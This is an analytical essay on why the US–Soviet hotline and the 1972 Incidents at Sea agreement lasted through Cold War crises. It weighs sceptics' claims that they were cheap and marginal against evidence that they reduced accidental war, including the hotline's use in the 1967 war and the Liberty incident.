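# Whether Cold War risk-reduction measures survived crises because they were cheap and marginal

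## The hotline, the naval rules and the crises they outlasted

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union made two modest agreements to lower the chance of war. The first, signed in June 1963, set up the hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. The second, the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas (INCSEA), followed in May 1972 and set rules for encounters between the two navies' ships and aircraft. Both stayed in force through crises that ended or froze other cooperation between the two countries. Sceptics argue that they lasted because they required little of either government and restricted nothing that mattered, so neither had a reason to drop them. Others argue that both governments kept them because they made accidental war less likely.

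### Risk reduction, confidence building and limits on weapons

A risk-reduction measure is an arrangement between rivals that aims to make accidental or unintended war less likely without cutting their forces. Confidence-building measures are a wider class that includes notifications, contacts and rules of conduct that make a rival's military activity easier to interpret. For example, a government might announce a large exercise in advance so that its neighbour does not have to guess why tanks are moving. The hotline and INCSEA fit both descriptions, and many writers do not separate the terms. Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh (2024) treat hotlines as confidence-building measures in *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures*, and look to the Cold War examples for ideas that the United States and China could adapt.

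Witherspoon and her co-authors use the negotiation expert William Ury's list of what makes decisions in a crisis risky: too little time, high stakes, missing information and few usable options. A link between leaders can save time and supply information during a crisis. Rules for ships make it less likely that one captain's misjudgement starts a crisis, but neither measure lowers the stakes.

Limits on weapons restrict what each side owns. At the same Moscow summit that produced INCSEA, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to 200 missile interceptors at two sites, and an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. To comply, each government had to leave some weapons unbuilt, and each needed a way to count the other's. INCSEA requires neither. The Federation of American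 Scientists points out that it has no direct effect on the size, weaponry or structure of either side's forces. A navy could double its fleet and still comply. The sceptics' suspicion starts from this difference between INCSEA and limits on weapons.

### The Cuban crisis and the link of 1963

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. President John Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, then bargained for several days by letter, through their embassies. On 26 October one of Khrushchev's letters reached the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. The embassy had to translate it before cabling it to Washington, and the cable (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962) is marked 7 p.m. According to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013), processing a message from Khrushchev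 took more than 12 hours during the crisis.

Meanwhile, events at sea continued, and Khrushchev noted in the letter that Soviet vessels would soon enter the zone the US Navy was patrolling. He proposed that Soviet ships carry no arms to Cuba and that the United States promise not to invade. A second letter the next day was harsher, demanding that the Americans also take their missiles out of Turkey. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller describes Kennedy and his advisers making decisions based on guesses about Moscow's intentions. Miller allows that ambiguity can sometimes help to defuse a crisis. The danger in 1962 was that they had to guess under intense pressure, with no quick way to ask.

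The idea of a direct link predated the crisis. The State Department's account, *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, traces it through nearly a decade of disarmament diplomacy. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and a conference of experts on the subject met in Geneva in 1958 but ended inconclusively. In the spring and summer of 1962, the American and Soviet governments each included better communication between leaders in their draft treaties on general disarmament. The idea made no further progress at that stage because the Soviet proposals on communication were part of a wider programme that the two sides had no prospect of agreeing on.

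After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States separated its proposal for a direct link from the package it had been part of. On 12 December 1962 it gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the negotiating body in Geneva, a working paper on reducing the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The paper proposed several measures that governments could adopt together or separately. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963, and the two delegations signed a memorandum on 20 June. In a speech at American University ten days before the signing, Kennedy had said the link was meant to avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings of the other's actions" in a crisis.

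The hotline was a telegraph line. Its main circuit ran by wire from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, and could carry messages both ways at once. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup. Teleprinters at each end sent typed text and printed the replies. There was no red telephone on the president's desk, and the American terminal was in the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon.

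Operators in Washington typed messages in English on a teleprinter, encoding equipment scrambled them, and within a few minutes an American-made machine in the Kremlin printed them for Soviet staff to translate. Moscow sent its messages in Russian, and Soviet machines in the Pentagon printed them. Each side therefore translated the messages it received and could judge for itself what a phrase meant. Each government also prepared the coded tapes that the other needed to read its messages. Under the annex to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), the Americans delivered their tapes to the Soviet embassy in Washington, and the Soviets delivered theirs to the American embassy in Moscow.

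According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the two governments chose text over a telephone because leaders speaking to each other would have depended on hurried interpretation, while a printed message gave them time to read and think. On 30 August 1963 Washington sent the first test, the typist's sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog followed by the numerals, to check that every key worked. Moscow replied in Russian, and operators then tested the line daily.

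The memorandum imposes few duties. Each government must keep its end of the link running and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. It does not oblige a leader to send a message in a crisis, to answer one, or to tell the truth in one. The American working paper had suggested reserving the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary consultation, but had called it unnecessary to list the occasions in advance.

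Both governments later improved the equipment. A September 1971 agreement added two satellite circuits, one on the American-led Intelsat system and one on the Soviet Molniya II, but they did not start working until January 1978. The radio circuit then closed, and the old wire circuit became the backup. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* also records a July 1984 agreement that added facsimile machines so that leaders could send maps and charts as well as text. Miller reports that a computer network for email began operating in January 2008.

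### Collisions at sea and the agreement of 1972

For two decades after the Second World War, most hostile encounters between the American and Soviet navies took place near the Soviet coast. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Navy began sending its ships much further out. The historian David Winkler, in a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), describes how these ships harassed American carrier groups that were launching aircraft or taking on supplies. Soviet crews aimed weapons at American ships, fired flares, dazzled them with searchlights and manoeuvred dangerously around them.

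The Americans also took part in these contests. Elmo Zumwalt, later the head of the US Navy, did so against a Soviet frigate in the Baltic in 1962 as captain of the USS Dewey, and called such contests an "extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet Navy, complained that American warplanes shadowed Soviet cargo ships to intimidate them and that American ships got in their way. The Soviets repeatedly protested about low passes by American jets.

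The American public took notice in May 1967, when two Soviet destroyers collided with the destroyer USS Walker on consecutive days, the 10th and 11th, as it hunted submarines with a task force in the Sea of Japan. American accounts have long called the first Soviet ship the Besslednyi, but Streifer and Sabitov (2020), in *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*, identify it as the Veskii, relying on its commander. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, proposed that the government consider letting the Navy open fire when Soviet ships challenged it in this way. President Lyndon Johnson preferred to talk, and in 1968 the United States proposed discussions on safety at sea (on 16 April according to Winkler, in March according to FAS). In May a Soviet aircraft crashed near the carrier USS Essex, but Moscow still did not take up the offer.

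It did so on 10 November 1970. The evening before, a Soviet destroyer had collided with the British carrier Ark Royal in the Mediterranean, and Soviet sailors had died. Winkler doubts that the collision explains the change of mind, because no bureaucracy reacts so quickly, and he looks for slower causes. One comes from the account of an American delegate, Captain Robert Congdon, who met a young Soviet commander at a reception in Leningrad and noticed that his hands were shaking. A senior Soviet captain explained that the fleet had grown faster than its supply of experienced officers, so it had given new missile ships to men in their early thirties, and the naval leadership worried about what they might do. Congdon was paraphrasing the conversation about twenty years later, so the wording deserves little weight, but the worry is plausible.

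Winkler's other possible reasons for the Soviets to sign are a merchant fleet that had become large and exposed, the Soviet Navy's low standing among the Soviet armed services, the credibility it would gain by dealing with the US Navy as an equal, and a wish to avoid wrecked ships and unintended fighting. Some of these reasons concern accidents and others concern prestige. Either kind would have been enough to justify signing, so we cannot tell from the signature alone which mattered more.

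The delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Smith, in *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, counts two sessions of nine days and credits the speed to naval staffs who dealt with practical matters away from political attention. The one stubborn disagreement was over fixed minimum distances between the two sides' ships and aircraft, which the Soviets wanted and the Americans refused. Fixed distances would have hampered American intelligence collection, which needed close approaches more than Soviet collection did because Soviet officers could learn a good deal from American ships open to visitors in foreign ports. Washington also feared setting a precedent for the law of the sea negotiations then under way.

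*NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (1971), a White House file from between the rounds that the CIA has released, shows how carefully the Americans guarded their freedom to operate. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that the first round had gone well, partly because the Soviets had been willing to put off subjects that the American delegation had no authority to discuss. Most of these concerned encounters between aircraft. The Soviets would expect some movement on them in a second round, and Kissinger ordered a study of the advantages and risks of holding that round before anyone agreed to it. His aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt wanted the study to ensure that the American position protected "our operational and intelligence interests".

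Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, recounts that the Soviets eventually gave way on distances and accepted general rules of conduct, on the promise that the two sides could return to the issue. Gorshkov and John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, signed INCSEA in Moscow on 25 May 1972, and it entered into force the same day.

The agreement requires ships to take steps to avoid collision, stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring where sea traffic is heavy. A ship watching another must keep a safe distance, which the text does not give in metres, so as not to embarrass or endanger it. Ships manoeuvring close together must use recognised international signals, and ships must warn the other side's vessels when submarines are exercising nearby. They may not stage mock attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges, which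 could dazzle an officer into steering the wrong way. Aircraft commanders must approach with the greatest caution and may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop anything hazardous near them.

INCSEA also requires each side to give notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Reports of incidents pass through the naval attachés at each embassy, so that one navy can complain to the other about a searchlight, for example, without the complaint becoming a diplomatic protest. At an annual review, each navy raises the other's violations. The first meeting of the committee that INCSEA created led to a protocol, signed in Washington in May 1973, that extended the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships.

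### The crises

Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, argues that INCSEA's negotiators had in mind periods of high tension, when a captain's or pilot's mistake could look like an act of war. Several such periods occurred before the Cold War ended. The 1967 war came before INCSEA, so it is evidence only about the hotline.

- June 1967: Israel fought Egypt, Jordan and Syria, with Washington and Moscow backing opposite sides; Simon and Simon, in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War*, identify it as the first time the two leaders used the link.
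- October 1973: Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, large American and Soviet fleets gathered in the Mediterranean, and the United States put its forces on worldwide alert.
- December 1979: Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and President Jimmy Carter answered with a grain embargo and asked the Senate to put off its vote on the SALT II arms treaty.
- December 1981: Poland's communist government declared martial law and arrested leaders of the Solidarity trade union, and President Ronald Reagan imposed sanctions on Poland and then on the Soviet Union.
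- September 1983: a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board, and ships of both navies then searched the same waters for the wreckage.

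## Stating the rival explanations so that evidence can separate them

Sceptics and defenders of the hotline and INCSEA agree that both measures were cheap and lasted, but they disagree about why they lasted. To settle that, we need to know what each explanation predicts besides survival.

### The sceptics' case

Lacy's *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building* (1991), a Pentagon-sponsored RAND study, examined the naval proposals that the Soviet Union had been making since 1986. They ranged from exchanging data on fleets to closing areas of sea to anti-submarine ships and aircraft. Lacy concluded that such measures tend to be either "manageable but marginal" or "unmanageable and unacceptable". Advance notice of large exercises would have had little practical effect, because interested governments generally knew the dates already. Sanctuaries for missile submarines would have had a large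 effect, but the United States would have had to gather its own submarines in a small area and tell the Soviets where it was.

This pattern follows from how governments choose what to sign. Lacy thought a proposal had a chance in the West only if it was simple, easy to verify and close to existing practice. He quotes Carl Ford, a Pentagon official, who told Congress in 1990 that the United States might accept notice of some exercises if the agreement did not limit its "operational flexibility". A navy that applies this condition will sign only measures that fit how it already operates. The sceptic can also cite the INCSEA talks, where the Americans refused fixed minimum distances.

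Lacy's verdict of "manageable but marginal" was about Soviet proposals of the late 1980s, and he did not extend it to the 1972 INCSEA agreement. He thought that more provisions of the INCSEA type could be useful, and he left room for modest steps that might help "even if inconvenient".

The strategist Colin Gray makes a more general argument in *An Approach to Naval Arms Control* (Gray 1989), a paper for the US Naval War College. He describes an "arms control paradox" in which states that badly need an agreement cannot reach one, because the hostility that creates the need also prevents agreement. By the time relations have improved enough for them to sign, the danger has receded. Gray adds that countries sliding towards war abandon the agreements that constrain them, as they did with the naval treaties of the interwar years. These claims imply that an agreement that survives a period of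 bad relations probably did not constrain its parties much.

The paradox explains INCSEA's signing better than its survival. Nixon and Brezhnev's governments signed it when relations were improving, as Gray would expect. But it remained in force in the early 1980s, when relations were bad and it was needed again. The hotline is harder for the paradox to explain, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on it only eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

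Gray also doubts that accidental war is a large problem. He finds no recorded case in modern history of anything resembling one, and he notes that nobody can know which accidents an agreement prevented. If accidental war is very rare, even a measure that halves the risk removes only a small probability of war. But a small probability of nuclear war is still worth some effort to remove, and Gray calls it entirely sensible for governments in the missile age to worry about accidents despite the historical record. He admits that the lack of evidence is also a problem for his own view that arms control tends to be modestly unhelpful. He scored four kinds of naval arms control against the US Navy's objectives, which he said was wholly a matter of judgement. Confidence-building measures scored best, and reducing the chance of inadvertent conflict was among the objectives that stood to gain most.

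The third argument is about what we can infer from a good record. Some scholars had found that governments usually keep their agreements without much threat of punishment, and concluded that punishment matters little. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) answers them with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at concerts there and in a district that has made no cuts, finds few in either, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose their agreements, so a clean record may only mean that they chose easy ones.

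The difficulty of the music corresponds to the depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so Downs and his co-authors suggest estimating it from their conduct at the time of signing or from the trend before it. They find little depth in the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, because the United States was building no land-based launchers at the time and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction.

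They support the argument with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to equal cuts. Each country would do best if it broke its promise while the other kept its own. The injured country can deter cheating by threatening to withdraw its cuts for a time. With the numbers they choose, a threat to retaliate for two periods supports a cut of 5 per cent, and even a threat to retaliate for ever supports a cut of only about 37 per cent. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. So if an agreement has no penalties and hardly anyone breaks it, there was probably little to gain by breaking it.

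Neither the hotline memorandum nor INCSEA contains penalties, so this argument gives us a reason to suspect that both are shallow, but much less reason to call them worthless. Downs and his co-authors list both among American arms agreements since 1945, and they introduce the hotline with the words "however valuable". They say that there is nothing wrong with a shallow agreement in itself, and they allow that its benefits might be fairly large. They object to using a record of easy agreements to predict how states will behave under demanding ones.

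### The case from mutual benefit

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin supplied the premise of the opposing account in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), one of the founding books of the field. Enemies who compete over nearly everything else can still cooperate to avoid a war that neither wants. Schelling and Halperin therefore used "arms control" to mean more than eliminating weapons. In a passage that Lacy quotes, they include "communications, traffic rules, or other arrangements" that governments add to their existing forces. The hotline, which came two years after the book, and INCSEA, which came eleven years after it, are especially clear examples of communications and traffic rules.

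The political scientist Robert Jervis explains that this tradition was concerned with inadvertent wars, meaning wars that states could have avoided without sacrificing their core values. If there are such wars, a well-designed measure against them would not require either side to give up anything it cares about deeply. The sceptic treats the small concessions required by the hotline and INCSEA as a sign that these measures were empty, but on Jervis's premise a useful measure could have required equally small concessions.

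Sean Lynn-Jones applied the argument to ships in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985). Rival navies can still share an interest in avoiding accidents, and a narrow rule of conduct can serve that interest without settling the rivalry. A captain who does not shine a searchlight onto another ship's bridge can still follow that ship all night. Lynn-Jones also reported that serious incidents had become rarer since 1972.

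Some opponents of newer agreements accept part of this. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues against a version of INCSEA for China, but allows that Washington and Moscow had a common interest in free navigation. One of its objections is that new measures are unnecessary because international collision regulations now provide accepted ways to prevent incidents. A measure can also be marginal, then, because it duplicates existing rules, so that a navy complying with it does only what it already had to do.

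The defenders also face a difficulty, because governments can share an interest in a measure for reasons other than safety. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control as one tool in a broader strategy of preventing war, designed to contain challenges to their dominance of the international system. A private line between Washington and Moscow would have suited two governments that wanted to manage the world's crises between themselves. The annual review also gave the Soviet Navy the prestige that Winkler thinks it may have wanted. Governments might keep a measure for reasons like these even if it prevented no accidents. The mutual-benefit explanation makes the stronger claim that they kept it because it made accidents less likely.

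We also cannot settle the matter from declared aims, because a sceptic can accept that the two governments meant INCSEA to prevent accidents and still doubt that it did.

### Cheap and marginal are separate properties

A measure is cheap if it requires a side to give up little money, military freedom or political standing. It is marginal if it makes little difference to what either side does or to the risk of war. A measure can be cheap, marginal, both or neither, although people often infer that a measure is marginal because it is cheap.

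| | Marginal | Valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Giving notice of exercises whose dates the other side already knows | Agreeing which side of the road to drive on |
| Costly | Announcing whether a warship entering a foreign port carries nuclear weapons | Cutting both fleets of attack submarines to 50 or 60 |

Three of these examples come from Lacy. Announcing the presence of nuclear weapons would have forced the United States to abandon its policy of neither confirming nor denying it, and would have caused trouble with the countries its ships visited. He expected no purely military effect, because people generally knew the truth already. Lacy himself suggested the submarine cut. The Soviet Union would have lost 200 boats or more, and he thought this would greatly reduce a threat that American ships faced nearly everywhere.

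The rule of driving on the right is the most important example for this dispute. Drivers give up almost nothing by following it, and it saves a great many lives. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, because once everyone else keeps to the right, nobody gains by driving on the left. Such a rule needs little enforcement, and the fact that drivers rarely break it is not evidence against its value.

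The hotline is fairly similar to the road rule. Neither government gains much by secretly letting its own end go dead, although either could use a working line to mislead the other. Encounters between warships fit the comparison less well, because a captain who makes the other ship turn away gains something, if only prestige, as Zumwalt's enjoyment of such contests suggests. INCSEA therefore requires captains to give up a small advantage, and we can learn something from whether they did.

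Depth does not measure value either. Downs and colleagues first define an agreement's depth as the share of the possible joint benefits that it captures. They then measure depth by the departure from expected conduct, which is easier to estimate, and concede that this will make agreements look shallower than they are where little cooperation is possible. In accident prevention the two measures can differ widely. Turning a gun away from another ship is a small change in conduct, yet it may remove much of the danger from an encounter. Evidence that INCSEA changed naval behaviour only slightly would therefore not show that it was marginal to safety.

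### A rule for keeping or suspending a measure

None of these sources sets out the choice a government faces when a crisis breaks out and it is looking for ways to protest. The rule that follows is this report's own way of describing that choice.

Let B be the safety benefit that the government expects from keeping the measure, and C the running cost, including any military freedom it gives up. If the government suspends the measure, it gains P, the political value of the protest, but it must later pay R to rebuild what it suspended. Keeping the measure is worth B − C to it, and suspending is worth P − R. It therefore keeps the measure when

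B + R > C + P

Either government can stop a bilateral measure from working, so the measure survives only if the inequality holds for both governments in every crisis.

Sceptics and defenders agree that C is small, but sceptics add that B is close to zero. If so, R is also close to zero, because nobody would rebuild something worthless. The left-hand side is then close to zero, and even a slight political gain would be reason enough to suspend the measure.

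A worthless measure is convenient to suspend, because the government can announce a stern response and lose nothing. Carter's grain embargo hurt American farmers, but calling off a naval meeting would have hurt no one if the meeting achieved nothing. So a sceptic who says that the measures lasted because they were cheap and marginal must also explain why neither government gave them up as a gesture.

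P may have been tiny for INCSEA, since a protest needs an audience and few people outside the two navies had heard of the agreement. If it was useless, the other side would also hardly have minded losing it. For the hotline, P may even have been negative, because a president who cut the line during a nuclear crisis would have alarmed voters and allies whether or not the line was useful. Concern for reputation could have lowered P for both measures, because a government worried about looking unreliable would see less to gain from suspending any agreement. Downs and Jones describe this concern as central to the standard theory of why states keep their agreements. Busy officials may also never have thought of suspending either measure.

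These answers are all plausible, and they can be checked. If INCSEA was safe because it was obscure, it should have been in more danger whenever a crisis drew public attention to it. If fear of looking reckless protected the hotline, we might find officials who considered cutting it and gave that fear as their reason for keeping it. A sceptic who offers none of these answers has not explained why the measures survived.

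Defenders also have to show that B mattered, because a large R could have kept a measure alive even if B was small. Suppose the US Navy expected a crisis to pass quietly but knew that it would want INCSEA again afterwards. Suspending the agreement would have given the Soviets a chance to revive their demand for fixed distances, so the Americans could have kept it mainly to avoid another negotiation. That would show that they saw some long-term value in the agreement, but not that its rules had made the crisis any safer.

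### How little survival alone can show

Invented numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose that in each of the four crises from October 1973 to September 1983, the chance of both governments keeping INCSEA was 98 per cent if the agreement was valuable. If it was cheap and marginal, the chance was 90 per cent, because a government would occasionally have wanted to drop it as a gesture that sacrificed nothing important.

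The agreement's chance of surviving all four crises is then about 0.92 (0.98⁴) if it was valuable and about 0.66 (0.90⁴) if it was marginal. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.4, the factor by which the agreement's survival should shift our odds. After ten years and four crises, a reader who started at even odds would be only 58 per cent confident that INCSEA was valuable.

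The result can easily be even smaller. If an obscure agreement makes a poor gesture, the 90 per cent should perhaps be 97. The ratio then drops to 1.04, and the reader's confidence ends at 51 per cent. The multiplication also assumes the crises are independent tests, but the same habits, and often the same officials, carried over from one to the next.

Survival is much better evidence about how burdensome a measure was. If a measure were so burdensome that one side had an even chance of dropping it in each crisis, it would have only about a 6 per cent chance of lasting through all four. A valuable measure that imposed little burden would be roughly 15 times as likely to survive. INCSEA's survival therefore mainly shows that its burden was small relative to its benefits, which hardly anyone disputes.

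To learn whether the link was also marginal, we need observations that are much more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose leaders would use a valuable link in seven out of ten grave crises, and a marginal one in two out of ten. A single observed use would then have a likelihood ratio of 3.5 in favor of the link being valuable, which is higher than the combined ratio for all four survivals.

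### Observations that would separate the explanations

The table sets out what we should expect to find in five parts of the record.

| Part of the record | If the measure was marginal | If it made accidents less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Use in crises | Leaders and navies rely on other channels, or use this one for show | They turn to it early and send messages that matter |
| Spending on upgrades | The equipment ages and nobody minds | Both sides pay for improvements, even when relations are bad |
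| Correction of violations | The same complaints come back every year | The conduct stops or becomes rarer after a complaint |
| Repair after a breach | Neither side hurries to restore the measure | Both restore it quickly and may tighten the rules |
| Suspension as a gesture | A government suspends it when it wants a free protest | Governments protest in other ways and keep its working parts going |

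Use in crises is the most direct evidence about B. The State Department's account, *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, cites two wars as proof of the hotline's value. The United States used it in 1967 to prevent misunderstanding of US fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and it was used again during the 1973 war. Besides counting messages, we need to know whether a message told the recipient something new and whether it arrived in time to affect a decision. Lack of use is weaker evidence than use, because a link can be worth having even if it is rarely needed.

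The State Department also treats the 1971, 1984 and 1988 agreements to modernise the hotline as a sign of its importance. A government that upgrades the hotline chooses to increase C, which it has little reason to do if it thinks B is zero. The 1984 agreement should count most, because the two governments reached it ten months after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner. But the cost was trivial compared with a defence budget, and ministries routinely replace old equipment.

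Whether violations were corrected can be asked mainly of INCSEA, which had an annual review, and the answer bears directly on whether the rules changed what crews did. A fall in the number of incidents is not enough to show that they did. Lacy reports that the Soviet Navy's presence far from home peaked around 1984 and then declined, and fleets that meet less often will collide less often under any rules. Ideally we would count incidents per encounter, or follow a particular complaint from one review to the next to see whether the behaviour stopped.

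Breaches help separate the explanations because they briefly show each government what it is like to go without the measure. If a link fails or a navy ignores the rules, and nobody tries hard to fix the problem, that is good evidence for the sceptics' view that the measure was marginal. A quick repair favours the defenders' view that governments valued it, particularly if the side that has to make the concession also has better reason to stay angry.

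The last part of the record deserves the most weight, because if the measures were as marginal as the sceptic says, suspending one would have been an easy way to show displeasure. The absence of a suspension is weak evidence in a quiet year, but stronger when a government was plainly searching for such gestures, as Carter's was in early 1980 and Reagan's was after martial law in Poland. We also have to check whether a measure was still operating and in use, since a government can leave an agreement in force while it ignores messages or sends junior officers to the meetings. The strongest evidence would be a government that cancelled the banquet but held the meeting, because it would have wanted the gesture and still judged the meeting too useful to give up.

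## Testing the hotline: what it cost and whether leaders relied on it

The hotline was cheap. In 2013 the American end employed 16 civilians at Fort Detrick, an Army post in Maryland. Eight were technicians and eight were linguists, and they worked around the clock. According to The Moscow Times' *50 Years Later, U.S.-Moscow Hotline Still Relevant* (2013), the station also handled secure lines for the Pentagon and the State Department, so the hotline was only part of its work. Even if each employee cost $200,000 a year, a generous guess, the payroll would come to $3.2 million, or about five dollars of every million in that year's U.S. military spending of roughly $600 billion.

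The link also cost neither side any military freedom, and it obliged neither leader to send a message or answer one.

Using the hotline could have other drawbacks. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, point out that leaders who write to each other within minutes may decide before slower information arrives and before they have consulted the allies whose fate they are discussing. Miller adds that such an exchange can leave most of a government, including its military, uninformed for a time. But a leader who feared these drawbacks could choose not to use the link, so they gave neither government much reason to shut it down.

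C was therefore close to zero in the rule for keeping or suspending a measure. The best evidence about B, the safety benefit, comes from June 1967, because historians can read the hotline messages and see when each one arrived.

### The weeks before the war

The hotline played no part in efforts to prevent the 1967 war. On 12 May the Soviet leadership gave Egypt a false report that Israeli troops were massing on the Syrian border. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, then expelled UN peacekeepers from Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel regarded the closure as an act of war. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Johnson exchanged letters through their embassies on 27 and 28 May. Kosygin warned that Soviet restraint would not last if Arab interests suffered. Johnson asked for parallel action to calm the crisis and got no reply.

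Simon and Simon count this silence against the Soviet Union, which they think was trying to keep the Americans out more than to stop a war. But Johnson didn't use the hotline either. Neither leader seems to have thought of it as a way to prevent a war between other countries, even one that could draw in their own.

### Twenty messages in six days

Israel attacked Egypt's airfields on the morning of 5 June. At 7:47 a.m. Washington time, the Soviet operators began sending a message from Kosygin, who first asked whether Johnson was standing by the machine. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, telephoned the president at 7:57 to tell him. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* reproduces their conversation from the official American records. Johnson said he could be there in ten minutes and asked what the Soviets would want him to do then, and McNamara said he didn't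 know.

Kosygin wrote that the great powers had a duty to secure an immediate end to the fighting, and he asked Washington to use its influence on Israel. In a reply sent at 8:57, Johnson agreed that they had this duty and said the United States was supporting action in the UN Security Council.

Over the next five days the two leaders brought the total to 20 messages, including one in which the White House repeated a cable from Secretary of State Dean Rusk to Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko. Kosygin started every exchange except the one about the USS Liberty.

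| Date | Messages | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 3 | Ending the fighting |
| 6 June | 4 | Terms of a ceasefire; Soviet press reports that American aircraft were fighting for Israel |
| 7 June | 2 | Whether the parties were obeying the ceasefire |
| 8 June | 5 | Israeli withdrawal; the attack on the Liberty |
| 9 June | 0 | |
| 10 June | 6 | The Soviet threat to act in Syria; ending the fighting there |

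Simon and Simon doubt that the first message was the emergency call it appeared to be. Kosygin proposed no steps of his own and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. He had also inspected the hotline machine before the war and remarked that he might need it soon. Simon and Simon suspect that the Soviet leadership had drafted the message in advance, perhaps to gain time for Arab armies that it still expected to do well. They admit that Moscow may not have known how far the fighting had spread. Even if the message was drafted in advance, a government that expects a war nearby may have innocent reasons for preparing one.

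The exchange had at least one practical effect that day. Eugene Rostow, a senior State Department official, told Israel's chargé d'affaires that there had been "quite constructive" contacts with the Soviets, who had not blamed Israel. Rostow asked him to cable home urging a rapid ceasefire. Washington would probably have urged a ceasefire anyway, but Rostow could now say that Moscow wanted one too.

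The hotline worked less well on 6 June. Kosygin asked for a ceasefire and a withdrawal behind the old armistice lines. At about 10 a.m. Johnson suggested that the Soviets support an American draft resolution that contained both, and Kosygin took eight hours to reply. By then the Soviet ambassador to the UN, Nikolai Fedorenko, had accepted a ceasefire with no mention of withdrawal. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the recollections of Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, who was with Johnson in Washington. He thought the Americans would probably have accepted withdrawal too, and that the Soviets had "suffered from a communications problem".

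Simon and Simon find that Gromyko's orders did allow Fedorenko to settle for a simple ceasefire, so he had not exceeded his instructions. But the orders reached New York late, and Moscow was in such a hurry that a deputy foreign minister telephoned on an open line to say they were coming. Johnson's message arrived after the two ambassadors had begun to meet, and the American ambassador had to pass on its contents himself. This is good evidence for Simon and Simon's view that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiation. Even if two leaders exchange terms in minutes, their diplomats, who have the actual text in front of them, can reach an agreement first.

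Johnson got a better result when he complained to Kosygin that Soviet newspapers were repeating Nasser's charge that American aircraft were taking part in the war. Protests through ordinary channels had done little. No American carrier had come within 400 miles of Israel, and Johnson told Kosygin that the Soviets knew where the carriers were. Moscow then asked its naval crews in the Mediterranean whether they had seen American planes join the attack on Egypt, and they had not. According to Simon and Simon, the accusation then disappeared from the Soviet media.

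Kosygin had never believed the charge, so Johnson's message cannot have corrected a dangerous belief among Soviet leaders. It did stop the Soviet press from spreading the charge. But Kosygin kept the result of the inquiry to himself, and four days later Johnson was still asking him to say publicly that the charge was false.

### The Liberty and the aircraft from the Saratoga

The strongest case for the hotline's safety value comes from 8 June, when Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. The commander of the US Sixth Fleet did not know who the attackers were, but he ordered the carriers America and Saratoga to launch armed aircraft and authorised the pilots to destroy the attackers if they had to. American warplanes were about to fly towards Egypt, which was accusing the United States of bombing it, while Soviet ships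 shadowed the fleet.

At 11:17 a.m. Washington time, Johnson wrote to Kosygin that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the ship in error and that aircraft from the Saratoga were on their way only to investigate. He asked Kosygin to inform the "proper parties". The message reached Moscow at 11:24, and within an hour Kosygin replied that he had passed it to Nasser.

Several American officials thought this was what the link was for. Walt Rostow, the president's national security adviser, told Johnson so that afternoon. The next day, Rusk told senators that they had used it "for the purpose for which it was invented", according to testimony reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*. Thompson thought the message had made a big impression on the Russians.

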